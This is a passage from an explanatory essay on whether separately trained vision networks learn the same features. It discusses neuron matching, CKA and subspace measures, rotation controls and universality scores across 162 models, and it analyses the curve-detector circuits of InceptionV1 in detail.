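| conv4 | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.477 | 0.488 |
| conv5 | 0.484 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.477 |

In the first two layers, a penalty of 0.001 set most of the weights to zero and hardly raised the error. With that penalty, the conv2 mapping used an average of 2.5 of 256 neurons to predict each neuron. For conv1, Li and colleagues chose a somewhat larger penalty, which reduced the average to 4.7 of 96 neurons, with an error of 0.235.

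Li and colleagues then grouped neurons that had large weights between them. The smallest groups mostly contained one neuron from each network. Some larger groups had four neurons from each, and the two sets spanned the same four-dimensional subspace in different ways. They concluded that different networks learn the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same basis vectors, which are the directions of individual neurons within those subspaces.

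The evidence for this is good in conv1 and weaker in conv2. With the largest penalty, the error is close to 0.5 in every layer, which is probably what a mapping gets if it predicts only the average. Relative to that baseline, the sparse mapping removes about half of the error in conv1 but only about a quarter in conv2, where dropping the penalty barely helps. So a few neurons predict a conv2 neuron about as well as the whole layer does, but neither predicts it well.

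From conv3 on, the mapping failed even without a penalty, and Li and colleagues said they did not fully understand why. The networks may really differ there, but the table also suggests a problem with how the mapping was trained. In conv3 the error is lower with a small penalty than with none, although a mapping without a penalty could use the same weights. Training therefore had not found the best linear mapping, and the errors for the deeper layers probably make the networks look more different than they are.

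### Matching whole subspaces

The groups of neurons that Li and colleagues found depended on the choice of penalty and clustering method. Wang, Hu and colleagues instead gave an exact definition of matching groups in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018). They represented a neuron's responses to all the test images as a vector $z$. A group of neurons spans a subspace, which consists of every weighted sum of their vectors. Because the next layer starts by taking weighted sums, two groups that span the same subspace can pass on the same information.

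A group $X$ in one network and a group $Y$ in the other form a match if every neuron lies close to the other group's subspace. For each neuron $x$ in $X$ this means

$$\mathrm{dist}\big(z_x, \mathrm{span}(z_Y)\big) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert z_x \rVert$$

and the same must hold for each neuron in $Y$. With $\varepsilon = 0$ the match has to be exact. A simple match is one that can't be broken down into smaller matches. The toy groups *h*, *v* and *p*, *q* form a simple match of two neurons against two, since *h* alone matches neither *p* nor *q*. If two networks contain the same neurons in a different order, all their simple matches are one against one. The size of the simple matches therefore shows how far the likeness extends to individual neurons.

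Wang and colleagues proved that every match is a union of simple matches and that one largest match contains all the others. To find the largest match, an algorithm starts with every neuron in both layers and deletes any neuron that is too far from the subspace spanned by the remaining neurons in the other layer. Each deletion shrinks a subspace, so the algorithm rechecks the remaining neurons until they all pass. The similarity of the two layers is the share of neurons that remain.

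They applied this to VGG and ResNet networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, with five seeds per architecture. The similarity was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in the deep networks. It was higher near the input, which they attributed to the shared pixels and the small number of weights per filter. It was sometimes higher near the output too, which they attributed to the networks having to give nearly the same answers. Even in those layers they found very few small simple matches.

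Different definitions of a match explain a large part of why this result looks much worse for convergence than Li and colleagues' finding that 83% of conv1 neurons have a partner with a correlation above 0.5. If we ignore mean activations, a neuron whose only partner has a correlation of 0.5 lies 0.87 times its own length from the subspace spanned by that partner. It would count as a match only with a very lenient $\varepsilon$.

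The rule for deleting neurons can also hide real overlap. Suppose one network has the neurons *h* and *v*, and the other has *p* = *h* + *v* and an unrelated neuron *r*. Both networks represent *h* + *v*, the total amount of edge. But *h* and *v* each lie 0.71 of their length from the subspace spanned by *p* and *r*. If $\varepsilon$ is less than 0.71, the algorithm deletes both, which leaves *p* with nothing to match, so the similarity is zero.

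Wang and colleagues asked in their conclusion whether the networks really had learned different things or whether subspace match was a bad measure. A reply, *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations* (2019), soon followed.

### Why whole-layer similarity can't settle the question

Other researchers moved to measures that give one overall score for two layers. A popular one is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) defines in its linear form as

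$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

$X$ has one row per image and one column per neuron of the first network, with each column's mean subtracted. $Y$ is the same for the second network. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator therefore sums the squared covariances between every neuron of one network and every neuron of the other. The denominator scales the result so that a layer compared with itself scores 1.

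The numerator can also be written as a sum over pairs of images:

$$\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{a,b} (x_a \cdot x_b)\,(y_a \cdot y_b)$$

where $x_a$ is the first network's response to image $a$, and $y_a$ the second's. So CKA is high when the images that are close together in one network are also close together in the other. It depends only on the relations between images within each network, and individual neurons drop out of the calculation.

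That is why CKA ignores rotation. Rotating a layer's activity replaces $X$ with $XQ$, where $QQ^\top$ is the identity matrix. The table of products between images becomes $XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$, the same as before. For the toy networks, going from *h*, *v* to *p*, *q* combines a rotation, a reflection and an overall scaling by √2. CKA ignores all three, so the two networks score 1 even though only one of them has a neuron for horizontal edges.

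The score can also understate how well neurons match. Suppose that *h* and *v* are uncorrelated and vary by the same amount, and that a third network has the neurons *h* and 3*v*. Its neurons correlate perfectly with those of the first network, and dividing the outgoing weight of 3*v* by three would give it the same output. Yet the CKA between the two is 10/(√2 × √82) = 0.78, lower than for the networks whose neurons don't match.

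Weak features also have very little influence on the score. Two layers might share one feature and each have a second that the other lacks, with all three features uncorrelated. If the shared feature's standard deviation is three times that of the others, CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99, even though each layer lacks one of the other's two features. A high score therefore doesn't prove that individual features are shared, even if a feature can be any direction in the layer.

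Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted combination of neurons in each of two layers so that the two combinations correlate as strongly as possible, then repeats this for further pairs. It ignores stretching as well as rotation, so it would treat all three toy networks as identical. A variant, SVCCA, first discards the directions along which each layer varies least.

These measures are still useful for finding which layers correspond. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that Kornblith and colleagues compared several measures in 2019 on networks that differed only in their seeds. CKA detected the similarity between corresponding layers, but several common measures did not. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes work in which networks trained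 with and without labels had very similar middle layers but different final ones. Such results are evidence that layers are organised alike, but researchers have to examine the neurons to learn whether they are alike too.

### Rotating the neurons on purpose

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, made use of the difference between strict and loose measures. They compared the same pairs of layers in three ways, by finding the table of weights $M$ that best turns one layer's responses into the other's:

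- For the linear score, $M$ can be any table of weights.
- For the Procrustes score, $M$ can only rotate or reflect.
- For the permutation score, $M$ can only reorder the neurons, which makes it a version of Li and colleagues' one-to-one matching.

Each score is the correlation between the second layer's responses and the transformed responses of the first. Kapoor and colleagues used two ResNets and two VGGs, trained on ImageNet from different seeds, and took the value at the centre of each channel. They acknowledge that using the centre value may underestimate similarity if the same feature appears at slightly different positions in two networks.

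All three scores fell with depth. The linear score was only a little higher than the Procrustes score, so a rotation can align most of what a linear map can. The permutation score was lower. Training made a large difference, especially in the deeper half of the networks, where the average Procrustes score was almost six times as high as in untrained networks.

They then tested whether the neurons themselves were alike. They rotated one network's responses at random and looked for the best one-to-one matching again. A random rotation keeps the subspace intact and scrambles the neurons. If two networks shared only subspaces, it should make no difference. These are the permutation scores for the least and the most similar convolutional layer of each network:

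| Network | Lowest, original | Lowest, rotated | Highest, original | Highest, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.202 | 0.154 | 0.721 | 0.581 |
| ResNet50 | 0.225 | 0.143 | 0.791 | 0.739 |
| VGG16 | 0.288 | 0.181 | 0.746 | 0.599 |
| VGG19 | 0.292 | 0.171 | 0.799 | 0.562 |

The rotation nearly always lowered the score. For ResNet18, Kapoor and colleagues report changes of between 10% and 202%, depending on the layer. A score can't drop by more than 100% without becoming negative, so these percentages must be relative to the rotated score. In the layer with the largest change, the original score was about three times the rotated one. Neurons in separately trained convolutional networks therefore resemble each other more than a shared subspace requires, which qualifies Li and colleagues' conclusion that only the subspaces are common.

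The rotated scores also provide a baseline for older results. In ResNet50, the best layer still scores 0.739 after rotation, even though its neurons are now arbitrary mixtures. Many neurons in such a layer probably respond to the same few strong patterns, so almost any mixture resembles almost any other. A correlation of 0.5 or even 0.7 between two neurons is then weak evidence that training has produced the same neuron twice. Li and colleagues did not run this control, so some of the partners they found in conv1 may correlate only for this reason.

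The result does not extend to vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches instead of sliding filters over it. Kapoor and colleagues looked at the vector in which a transformer collects information about the whole image, and found that a random rotation made no measurable difference to the permutation score. A transformer doesn't apply a ReLU to each number in this vector before passing it on, which is probably why training does little to line up features with single neurons there. The linear and Procrustes scores were again similar, so two transformers may still share features as directions.

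Kapoor and colleagues also measured similarity during training. Nearly all of the eventual alignment appeared within the first epoch (one pass through the training photographs), long before accuracy stopped improving. They take this as evidence against the contravariance principle, the idea that networks become alike because a hard task has few good solutions. They think that shared image statistics and the networks' design matter more, which agrees with what Chowers and Weiss found in the first layer. But one pass through ImageNet covers 1.2 million photographs, enough to learn a good deal about the task, and Kapoor and colleagues did not measure when within the epoch the alignment appeared. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), which develops a mathematical version of the principle, cites Kapoor and colleagues' above-chance matching scores as support for it.

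The similarity also depends on the test images. On 17 sets of images that differed from the training photographs, the early layers of two networks stayed about as similar, but the later layers diverged, most of all on the sets where the networks' accuracy was lowest. Two late layers that agree on ordinary photographs may therefore compute different things, and a comparison that uses only those photographs would not show this.

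### Universality scores for 162 models

Most of these studies compared a few networks of similar design. In May 2026, Mahner, Lam and colleagues compared 162 models, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers, in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. Some had learned from labelled images, some from unlabelled images and some from images with captions. Matching their neurons directly would be hard, since the models have layers of different sizes and some may have no meaningful neurons to match. Mahner and colleagues instead compared how each model groups the same set of photographs.

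They used 22,248 photographs of objects, 12 for each of 1,854 categories, and recorded each model's responses in its penultimate layer. For every pair of photographs they computed a similarity that is 1 if the model responds identically to both and falls towards 0 as the responses move apart. This gives a table $S$ for each model with a row and a column for every photograph. They then looked for a smaller table $W$ with 50 columns and no negative entries such that

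$$S \approx WW^\top$$

Each column of $W$ is a dimension, which assigns every photograph a loading of zero or more. Photographs of food might have high loadings on one dimension, and red photographs on another. If two photographs have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on the same dimension and zero on all the others, their similarity is 0.56.

To compare two models, Mahner and colleagues paired their dimensions one to one, much as Li and colleagues had paired neurons. The agreement between two paired dimensions is the squared cosine of the angle between their lists of loadings, which is 1 for proportional lists and 0 for lists with no photographs in common. The universality score of dimension $k$ in model $m$ is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 models:

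$$U(m,k) = \frac{1}{161}\sum_{m' \ne m} \cos^2\!\big(w_{m,k},\, w_{m',\pi(k)}\big)$$

where $\pi(k)$ is the partner of $k$ in model $m'$. Lists of positive numbers always overlap somewhat, so they corrected the scores for the agreement that remains after shuffling the photographs. A score near 0 then means agreement at chance level.

The 8,100 dimensions scored between 0.0003 and 0.54, with a median of 0.22. Separate runs on the same model agreed only to a median of 0.84, so a perfect score isn't realistic. The most universal dimension reached 64% of that median. Most models had at least one dimension in the top quarter of all scores and at least one in the bottom quarter.

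Raters then looked at the 64 photographs with the highest loadings on each of 1,059 dimensions. They found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. The most universal dimensions mostly grouped photographs by kind of object, such as animals or food. The model-specific dimensions that raters could interpret tended to reflect visual properties such as colour or texture.

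This is compatible with the older finding that networks share edges and colours, because that finding is about early layers and Mahner and colleagues mainly studied the last layer before the output. Their choice of images probably contributed too, since having twelve photographs per category makes it easy for a dimension to follow categories. However, when they repeated the analysis with cluttered scenes from another collection, the ranking of the models stayed largely the same, with a correlation of 0.81.

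Mahner and colleagues found that a model's accuracy and size did not predict how universal its dimensions were. They also found no significant effect of architecture among 64 models trained on the same ImageNet task, and they conclude that no single design choice explains universality. Models with more universal dimensions were better at predicting both neural activity in the visual cortex of macaques and people's judgements of which objects are alike.

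The Taskonomy models are an exception. These are 25 networks that share one design, ResNet-50, and were trained on the same data for different visual tasks, such as removing noise, estimating depth or classifying objects. Average scores for each type of task ranged from 0.05 to 0.12, well below the median of 0.22 for the full set. Among the 25 networks, those trained to recognise objects or scenes scored highest and those trained on two-dimensional tasks scored lowest, with the denoising network last. In a separate comparison of four models that differed only in their training images, the one trained on faces alone scored 0.056, and those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106.

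So a network's task and training images seem to matter. A universality score measures agreement with the other models in the set, most of which were trained on ImageNet or on large collections of images from the web. Dimensions that follow object categories may score highly partly because so many of the models learned to tell objects apart. Removing whole families of models left the ranking mostly intact, but Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their set favours models built for tasks that people find useful.

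They describe the convergence as "far from complete". The dimensions peculiar to one model contributed about as much to its similarity table as the universal ones did. The scores also don't show whether any neurons are shared. The table $S$ depends only on distances between responses, which a rotation leaves unchanged, and only the ban on negative loadings singles out particular dimensions. Two models could therefore share a dimension for animals even if neither has an animal neuron. The method can also miss shared features, because a decomposition into 50 non-negative dimensions can't recover features stored in superposition, some of which may be common to many models.

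## Curve detectors: how they behave and how they are built

Two neurons that match may still detect different things. Olah and colleagues give the example of fur and dogs' bodies in *Zoom In*. They proposed instead to first establish what a few neurons in one network detect and how the network computes it, and then look for the same features in other networks. The neurons they studied most closely are ten curve detectors in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1.

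Curves are a convenient test case. Curve detectors are only modestly more complex than Gabor filters, which almost everyone accepts as real features. A program can draw curves at any orientation and radius, and the neurons that detect them are close enough to the pixels that a person can trace their connections back to the input. Still, finding curves in arbitrary photographs remains hard for hand-designed software, and InceptionV1's training rewards only correct labels, not curve detection.

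The researchers were on OpenAI's Clarity team. They expected to spend a week on the ten neurons but spent months. The online journal Distill published their results in a series called the Circuits thread, which it describes as early-stage exploratory research.

### Ten neurons and four claims

The ten neurons respond to curved boundaries as well as curved lines. They all prefer a radius of about 60 pixels but differ in orientation, meaning the direction in which the curve bulges. Because a curve has to turn a full 360° to look the same again (a straight line needs only 180°), ten evenly spaced detectors would be 36° apart. The team did not count as curve detectors neurons that use curves to detect something more specific, such as circles, spirals or S-shapes, or neurons that detect lines and sharp corners.

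All ten curve detectors are in mixed3b's 5 × 5 branch, the 96 of the layer's 480 neurons that have 5 × 5 filters. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) counted 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b, including the circle and spiral detectors, and found all of them in this branch. If the 30 had been scattered at random, the chance of this would be less than 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. Filter size can't be the whole explanation, even though large filters are useful for long shapes, because the 5 × 5 branch of the previous layer, mixed3a, specialises in colour and has no curve detectors.

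The team made four claims about the ten neurons. Causality means the neurons fire because of curves themselves, not something that tends to appear alongside them. Generality means the neurons respond to many kinds of curve, whatever the colour, brightness or texture, and over a wide range of radii. Purity means they have no important second function, so they are not polysemantic. Family means they detect the same thing in different orientations and together cover all orientations. The evidence is better for some claims than for others.

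### What makes a curve neuron fire

The evidence that curves cause these neurons to fire comes mainly from feature visualization, in which a program starts with noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to make a chosen neuron respond more strongly. For the curve neurons, it always produced curves, even with an added diversity term that rewards the program for making images that differ from one another. A neuron that responded equally to curves and cat faces would probably have produced some of each. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the neuron's activity, so the result can't be explained by objects that happen to appear together in photographs.

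Feature visualization only finds the images that a neuron responds to most strongly, though. A neuron could respond most strongly to curves and still respond weakly to many other things. To check this, the team examined one of the ten curve detectors, neuron 379, on ImageNet photographs. Its average value before the ReLU is about −200, and it fires in only 11% of cases. Strong responses are much rarer, because the number of cases falls exponentially as the activation rises.

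The team randomly sampled image patches from different parts of this range. The patches with the strongest responses contained curves like those in the feature visualization. Weak responses came from imperfect curves, such as those that were too flat or slightly misaligned. Patches with responses near zero mostly showed straight lines or no arc, though some contained curves about 45° from the preferred orientation. The most negative responses came from curves more than 45° from it.

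Many of the photographs with the strongest responses show clocks, so neuron 379 might be detecting clocks. Its activation is a single number for the whole patch, which can't show what in the patch caused the response. The team therefore calculated each mixed3a neuron's contribution by multiplying its activity by its weight to neuron 379, then used feature visualization to draw images that would excite the largest contributors. These images showed that neuron 379 was responding to the curves in the photographs.

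### Labelling 800 images by hand

One member of the team also sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly neuron 379 had responded to them. The sample contained a fixed number of patches from each band of activation 100 units wide, so that the rare strong responses were well represented. There were four labels:

- A curve had roughly the preferred orientation and crossed most of the patch.
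- An imperfect curve had at least one serious defect, such as an angle interrupting the arc.
- An opposing curve was more than 45° from the preferred orientation.
- An unrelated image had no curve.

The labels matched the activations well, and the strongest responses were almost all to curves. But neuron 379 also fired, mostly weakly, for many patches labelled as unrelated. When the team drew the contributions for those patches, many of the drawings contained a faint curve. The labeller had found faint curves hard to judge because looking at hundreds of curves had given him afterimages. The team suggested that the neuron was detecting real curves that he had missed.

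This may be right, but the drawings are weaker evidence than they seem. Many of the mixed3a neurons that feed neuron 379 are early curve detectors, so an image drawn to excite them will probably contain a curve even if the photograph doesn't. An independent check would need a second labeller, or curves whose positions were known in advance.

The labels also can't give a useful figure for recall, the share of all curves that the neuron detects. Suppose that, out of a million positions, the neuron fires strongly at 1,000, all real curves, and doesn't fire at all at 890,000. If the labeller mistakes just 1% of those 890,000 positions for curves, the 8,900 errors count as misses, and recall comes out at about 10%. Halving the labeller's error rate would nearly double that figure. For this reason the team did not publish a precision-recall curve, the usual summary of a detector's performance.

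They used the neuron's expected activation instead. This is its average output, which we can divide among the different levels of activation:

$$\mathbb{E}[a] = \sum_a a\,p(a)$$

where $p(a)$ is the probability of activation $a$. A level counts for more if it is common, and also if it is high, since a high activation has more effect on the next layer. If the activations above zero follow an exponential distribution exactly, only 5% of them are more than three times the average, but those 5% supply 20% of the total.

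By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of neuron 379's output. The other 45% comes from patches that the labeller put in the other two groups, which the team attributes to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. If so, curve detection is its only function, but the labels alone don't rule out a sizeable secondary function at low activations. *Zoom In* claims more cautiously that any other stimulus must be rare or cause weaker responses.

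### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

To test whether the ten neurons form a family, the team chose photographs that excite one of them, rotated the photographs in steps, and recorded the responses of all ten. Each neuron's tuning curve has a single, roughly bell-shaped bump around its preferred orientation. As one neuron's response fades, the next one starts to fire. This sequence would be unexpected if the neurons detected ten different things that happened to look curved.

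Photographs can't easily be varied in other ways, so the team also drew artificial curves. They changed orientation and radius independently and plotted each neuron's response as a map. The drawings that activated a neuron most strongly had about the same orientation and curvature as its feature visualization, and they raised its response to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs.

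These activations have a much longer tail than a normal distribution, under which a response that large would be practically impossible. If neuron 379's activations after the ReLU were exactly exponential, a response of that size would occur at about one position in 600,000. InceptionV1 computes mixed3b at 784 positions per photograph, so that would be once in several hundred photographs. Photographs rarely contain the clean, isolated curves on a plain background that can make up almost all of a drawing.

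On the maps, the region of strong response is a triangle because each neuron responds to a wider range of orientations when the curve is tighter. An arc 90 pixels long turns through 17° at a radius of 300 pixels, 86° at a radius of 60 and 172° at a radius of 30. A tight curve therefore contains pieces that match many more detectors than a nearly straight one does.

The team repeated the test with coloured curves and with filled shapes instead of outlines, and the neurons still responded. This is the best evidence that the neurons respond to curves in general, because the team varied one property at a time.

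The neurons also respond somewhat to straight edges, but only in a narrow band of orientations. This might be consistent with detecting curves, since a straight edge can be treated as a curve of infinite radius, or it might mean that the neurons respond to anything with edges in roughly the right places. To find out, the team drew angles made of two straight arms. The map for angles shows two lines of response, one for each arm, where that arm lies along the preferred curve. The response is strongest where the lines meet, at the angle that most resembles the curve.

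They then rounded off the corner in stages until the angle became an arc. The peak grew stronger with each stage, and the space between the two lines gradually filled in. So the neuron responds partially to one well-placed edge, more to two, and most to a smooth curve, without sharply separating curves from everything else.

### Sharp changes, gaps and combing

The same maps contain thin wisps, where a change in a curve's orientation or radius that a person can barely see changes the response by several standard deviations. The team found similar fragility in other families, starting with the edge detectors in the network's second layer. They varied only two properties, so changes to individual pixels could presumably affect the response even more. The claim of generality is therefore true of broad properties such as colour but not of every small variation. Comparisons between networks can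 miss this fragility, because two neurons with similar tuning curves may still react differently to small changes in the same image.

The family also has gaps in the orientations it covers. The team summarised the responses in a radial tuning curve, a circular plot in which the distance from the centre at each angle is the response to a curve of that orientation. The plot for mixed3b has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Neurons called double curve detectors respond to curves in two orientations and help to fill the gaps, but they are not pure curve detectors and are not among the ten. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later used a sparse autoencoder to find directions for several of the missing orientations.

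Oddly, curve neurons also respond to short lines perpendicular to the curve, on both its inner and outer sides. The team called this combing because the feature visualizations look like a curve with the teeth of a comb. Combing also affects detectors for lines and for other shapes made from lines. When the team used curve neurons in a prototype that traced curves in photographs, the traces had unwanted perpendicular lines sticking out.

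The team considered several explanations for combing and didn't settle on one. Many curved objects have perpendicular marks, like the spokes of a wheel or the minute marks on a clock. Combing might also help later neurons detect fur, or it might measure contrast between the curve and its surroundings.

The comb pattern could also be a side effect of how the network builds its detectors, with no use in itself. A line detector has to distinguish a single line from a texture of many parallel lines, so nearby parallel lines should reduce its response, but only up to a limit. In the second layer, lines in one direction inhibit detectors for edges in the perpendicular direction. Suppose a perpendicular-edge detector has an activity of 2 and adds half of that, 1, to a curve neuron. Parallel lines can reduce the edge detector's activity to zero, which removes that 1, but they can't remove more because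 a ReLU's output is never negative. Exciting the curve neuron with perpendicular edges would then be a simple way to limit the inhibition from parallel lines.

### From edges to early curves

The curve detectors are in the fifth layer of InceptionV1, counting each group of parallel branches as one layer. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, Gabor filters combine into rough line detectors, which combine into detectors for lines and early curves, and these combine into the full curve detectors.

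The first layer, conv2d0, contains mostly Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors. Many of the Gabor filters come in pairs with opposite signs, like the two vertical-edge neurons described earlier, and the second layer, conv2d1, adds such pairs together. If the first filter's weighted sum is $x$, the second's is $-x$, and after the ReLU their total is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x|$$

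For $x = 3$ the pair contributes 3 and 0, and for $x = -3$ it contributes 0 and 3, so the result is the same whichever side of the edge is dark. These neurons also combine filters with similar orientations, which makes them less sensitive to an edge's exact position. In both respects they resemble Hubel and Wiesel's complex cells.

In the third layer, conv2d2, 3 × 3 filters combine these edges at different positions. About a quarter of its neurons detect lines, and the layer also contains two early kinds of curve detector. Concentric curve neurons respond to several small nested curves with the same orientation and increasing radii. The team believes they help later curve detectors respond to curves with a wide range of radii. Combed edge neurons respond to a line with shorter lines sticking out of it and contribute to the combing in later layers.

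Colour contrast enters the same path. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that colour-contrast detectors of every hue excite a horizontal line detector when the contrast runs across the line, and inhibit it when the contrast runs the other way. The line detector can therefore find a red-green boundary as well as a blue-yellow one, and it passes on very little information about the colours. This is probably part of why the final curve neurons are so insensitive to colour.

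Mixed3a, the fourth layer, has curve detectors that look much like the final ones, except that they also respond weakly to curves rotated 180° from their own orientation. The team calls these weak responses echoes. The curve neurons in conv2d2 have echoes too, but the curve neurons in mixed3b do not.

### The weights from early curves to full curves

Each curve neuron has a 5 × 5 grid of weights for each neuron in mixed3a. Olah and colleagues showed these grids for pairs of early and full curve detectors, where positive weights excite the full detector and negative ones inhibit it.

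When both neurons have the same orientation, the strong positive weights form a curve across the grid in the shape that the later neuron detects, with small negative or zero weights around it. In effect, the later neuron responds to shorter curves that are tangent to the arc at each point along it. If the orientations differ slightly, the weights are often stronger at the end of the arc where the two match better. If the orientations are opposite, the weights along the arc are negative.

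A made-up example shows what this achieves. Suppose a full detector takes input from five points along an arc. At each point it adds the activity of the early detector for upward-bulging curves and subtracts the activity of the one for downward-bulging curves. A second full detector does the reverse. Suppose also that the early detectors have echoes of 0.3 and respond a little to straight lines.

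| Stimulus | Early detector, upward | Early detector, downward | Full detector, upward | Full detector, downward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward curve | 1 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Straight line | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Downward curve | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |

For the upward curve, the first full detector receives 5 × (1 − 0.3) = 3.5. The second receives −3.5, which the ReLU turns into zero, so inhibition between opposites has removed the echo. A curve that matches at only one of the five points would give the first detector 0.7, so a full detector needs a long curve to respond strongly. A straight line excites both early detectors equally, so their signals cancel. In the real network the cancellation is less complete, since the full curve neurons respond to some straight edges.

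These displays simplify the connection between mixed3a and the 5 × 5 filters. To save computation, InceptionV1 first combines the 256 channels of mixed3a into 32 channels with 1 × 1 filters, then applies a ReLU before the 5 × 5 filters. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together and acknowledge that this ignores the ReLU.

The omission can matter. Suppose an early neuron has a weight of −1 to one of the 32 channels, and the channel has a weight of −2 to a curve neuron. The product is +2, so the display would show excitation. But if nothing else activates that channel, the early neuron pushes it below zero, the ReLU sets it to zero, and the curve neuron receives nothing. The early neuron has an effect only when another neuron is already exciting the channel. The pattern in the displays is too orderly to be an accident, but the displayed weights don't exactly match what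 the network computes.

Curve neurons also receive many small weights from other neurons. The team saw no sign of a second feature in these weights, but did not know what most of them were for.

### Equivariance

The grids of weights also turn with the detectors. The grid for a curve bulging to the right looks like the grid for a curve bulging upward, rotated by 90°. Olah and colleagues call this equivariance, a term from mathematics. A function $f$ is equivariant under a set of transformations if, for every transformation $g$,

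$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

Here $x$ is an image, $f(x)$ is the list of the ten curve neurons' responses at one position, and $g$ is a rotation around that position. On the left, $g$ rotates the image, and on the right, it moves each response to the next neuron in the list. Suppose the ten detectors are evenly spaced, and a curve produces a response of 9 in neuron 1, 4 in its neighbours (neurons 2 and 10), and 0 in the rest. After a rotation of 36°, neuron 2 should respond with 9 and neurons 1 and 3 with 4.

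The curve neurons satisfy this only approximately. They aren't evenly spaced, some orientations are missing, and the copies may differ slightly in their wiring.

If two layers are both equivariant, the weights between them should depend only on the relation between the two neurons. For any rotation $T$,

$$W_{a \to b} = W_{T(a) \to T(b)}$$

provided that the grid of weights turns as well. Olah and colleagues illustrate this with four early and four full curve detectors, each 90° from the next. Between them there are 16 grids, or 400 weights. Exact equivariance would leave only four different grids, for relative angles of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and therefore 100 independent weights. In the real network, the four grids that link matching orientations are excitatory and the others are inhibitory. Olah and colleagues say that they chose these neurons because their weights were clean and their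 spacing even, so other curve neurons probably follow the pattern less closely.

The saving grows when it applies at every layer, and Shah's summary gives a factor of about 50 for the whole curve circuit. Without it, a person could hardly understand so many weights.

Equivariance is common in InceptionV1 and takes forms other than rotation. Circle detectors appear at different sizes in different layers, and colour detectors appear in different hues. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common and mirrored pairs more common, such as snout detectors for dogs facing left and right. This makes sense because edges in photographs can run in any direction, but dogs are usually upright.

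Translation is the only symmetry that InceptionV1 does not have to learn, because a convolutional network applies each filter at every position. A fully connected network, in which every neuron has a separate weight for every pixel, learns the same Gabor filter repeatedly at different positions. Engineers can build in rotation too, and Olah and colleagues used this to test their understanding. They trained a network roughly modelled on InceptionV1 in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to be invariant to rotation.

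The network classified photographs very poorly because nobody had tuned it. Even so, its layer corresponding to mixed3b contained detectors for curves, object boundaries and parted fur. The design guaranteed rotated copies of features, but training determined which features. Olah and colleagues count this as a successful prediction, though they compared the families by eye and report no measure of their similarity.

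### What the next layer does with curves

The next layer, mixed4a, combines the curve neurons into detectors for larger shapes. A circle detector is excited by an upward-bulging curve at the top of its filter, a downward-bulging one at the bottom, and so on around the edge. Other neurons, which the team calls evolute detectors, respond to curves that all bulge towards the middle. Both kinds combine a family of rotated curve neurons into a single neuron that responds in much the same way however the image is turned.

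This wiring appears at several scales. Detectors for small curves in conv2d2 feed detectors for small circles in mixed3a, and the larger curve detectors in mixed3b feed large circle detectors in mixed4a. Mixed4a also has spiral detectors and the first detectors of three-dimensional shape, many of them in its 5 × 5 branch.

The network builds spiral detectors from the curve neurons, which would be strange if those neurons detected clocks. This is further evidence that they detect curves, but it covers only the strongest connections, and a minor second function could easily act through weaker ones.

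Mixed4a also contains neurons that look like curve detectors at first. One of them, neuron 406, seems to respond most to upward-facing curves but has confusing secondary responses at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the team describes it as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions. Anyone relying only on feature visualization or a few drawn curves could have mistaken it for a curve detector, and researchers looking for curve detectors in other networks could make the same mistake.

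### A curve detector written by hand

As a further test, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built the detectors from scratch. *Curve Circuits* describes an artificial network whose weights came from the team's understanding of the circuit instead of from training. According to Olah's talk slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020), the network has hundreds of neurons in five layers, leading up to curve detectors, and a small Python program filled in the weights.

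Shah adds that it has around 50,000 parameters and that one of the researchers set them without looking at the weights of InceptionV1. Equivariance makes this manageable, because a program can rotate one pattern of weights, such as a line of tangents, to produce the others, so nobody has to choose each number individually. The same rule also applies at several layers. Each family of shapes has positive weights to the next family along the tangent of the shape being built.

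The team then showed the same drawn curves to both networks. *Curve Circuits* reports that the artificial neurons approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

This shows that the team's account of the circuit is complete enough to build a working curve detector from. A program with a crucial step missing would fail to detect curves, whereas the same gap in a verbal explanation could go unnoticed. The result also shows that the many small weights the team didn't understand aren't needed for detecting drawn curves.

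The hand-written network may lack features needed for photographs. According to Shah, it was not robust to colours and textures, unlike InceptionV1. Generality was one of the team's four claims about the natural neurons, so the hand-written network leaves out part of what the team said those neurons do. The missing part may also be the more complicated one, since a detector doesn't have to ignore fur, shadows or background clutter in a clean drawing.

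Similar behaviour also doesn't prove that the two networks work in the same way. Two circuits can respond identically to every drawn curve but compute those responses differently, like the two kinds of dog-head detector described earlier. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses the tangent method comes from its own weights. The hand-written network shows that the method is sufficient to produce similar behaviour. The team sensibly set the weights without consulting the original, but they had already studied it for a long time, so the two designs are not independent.

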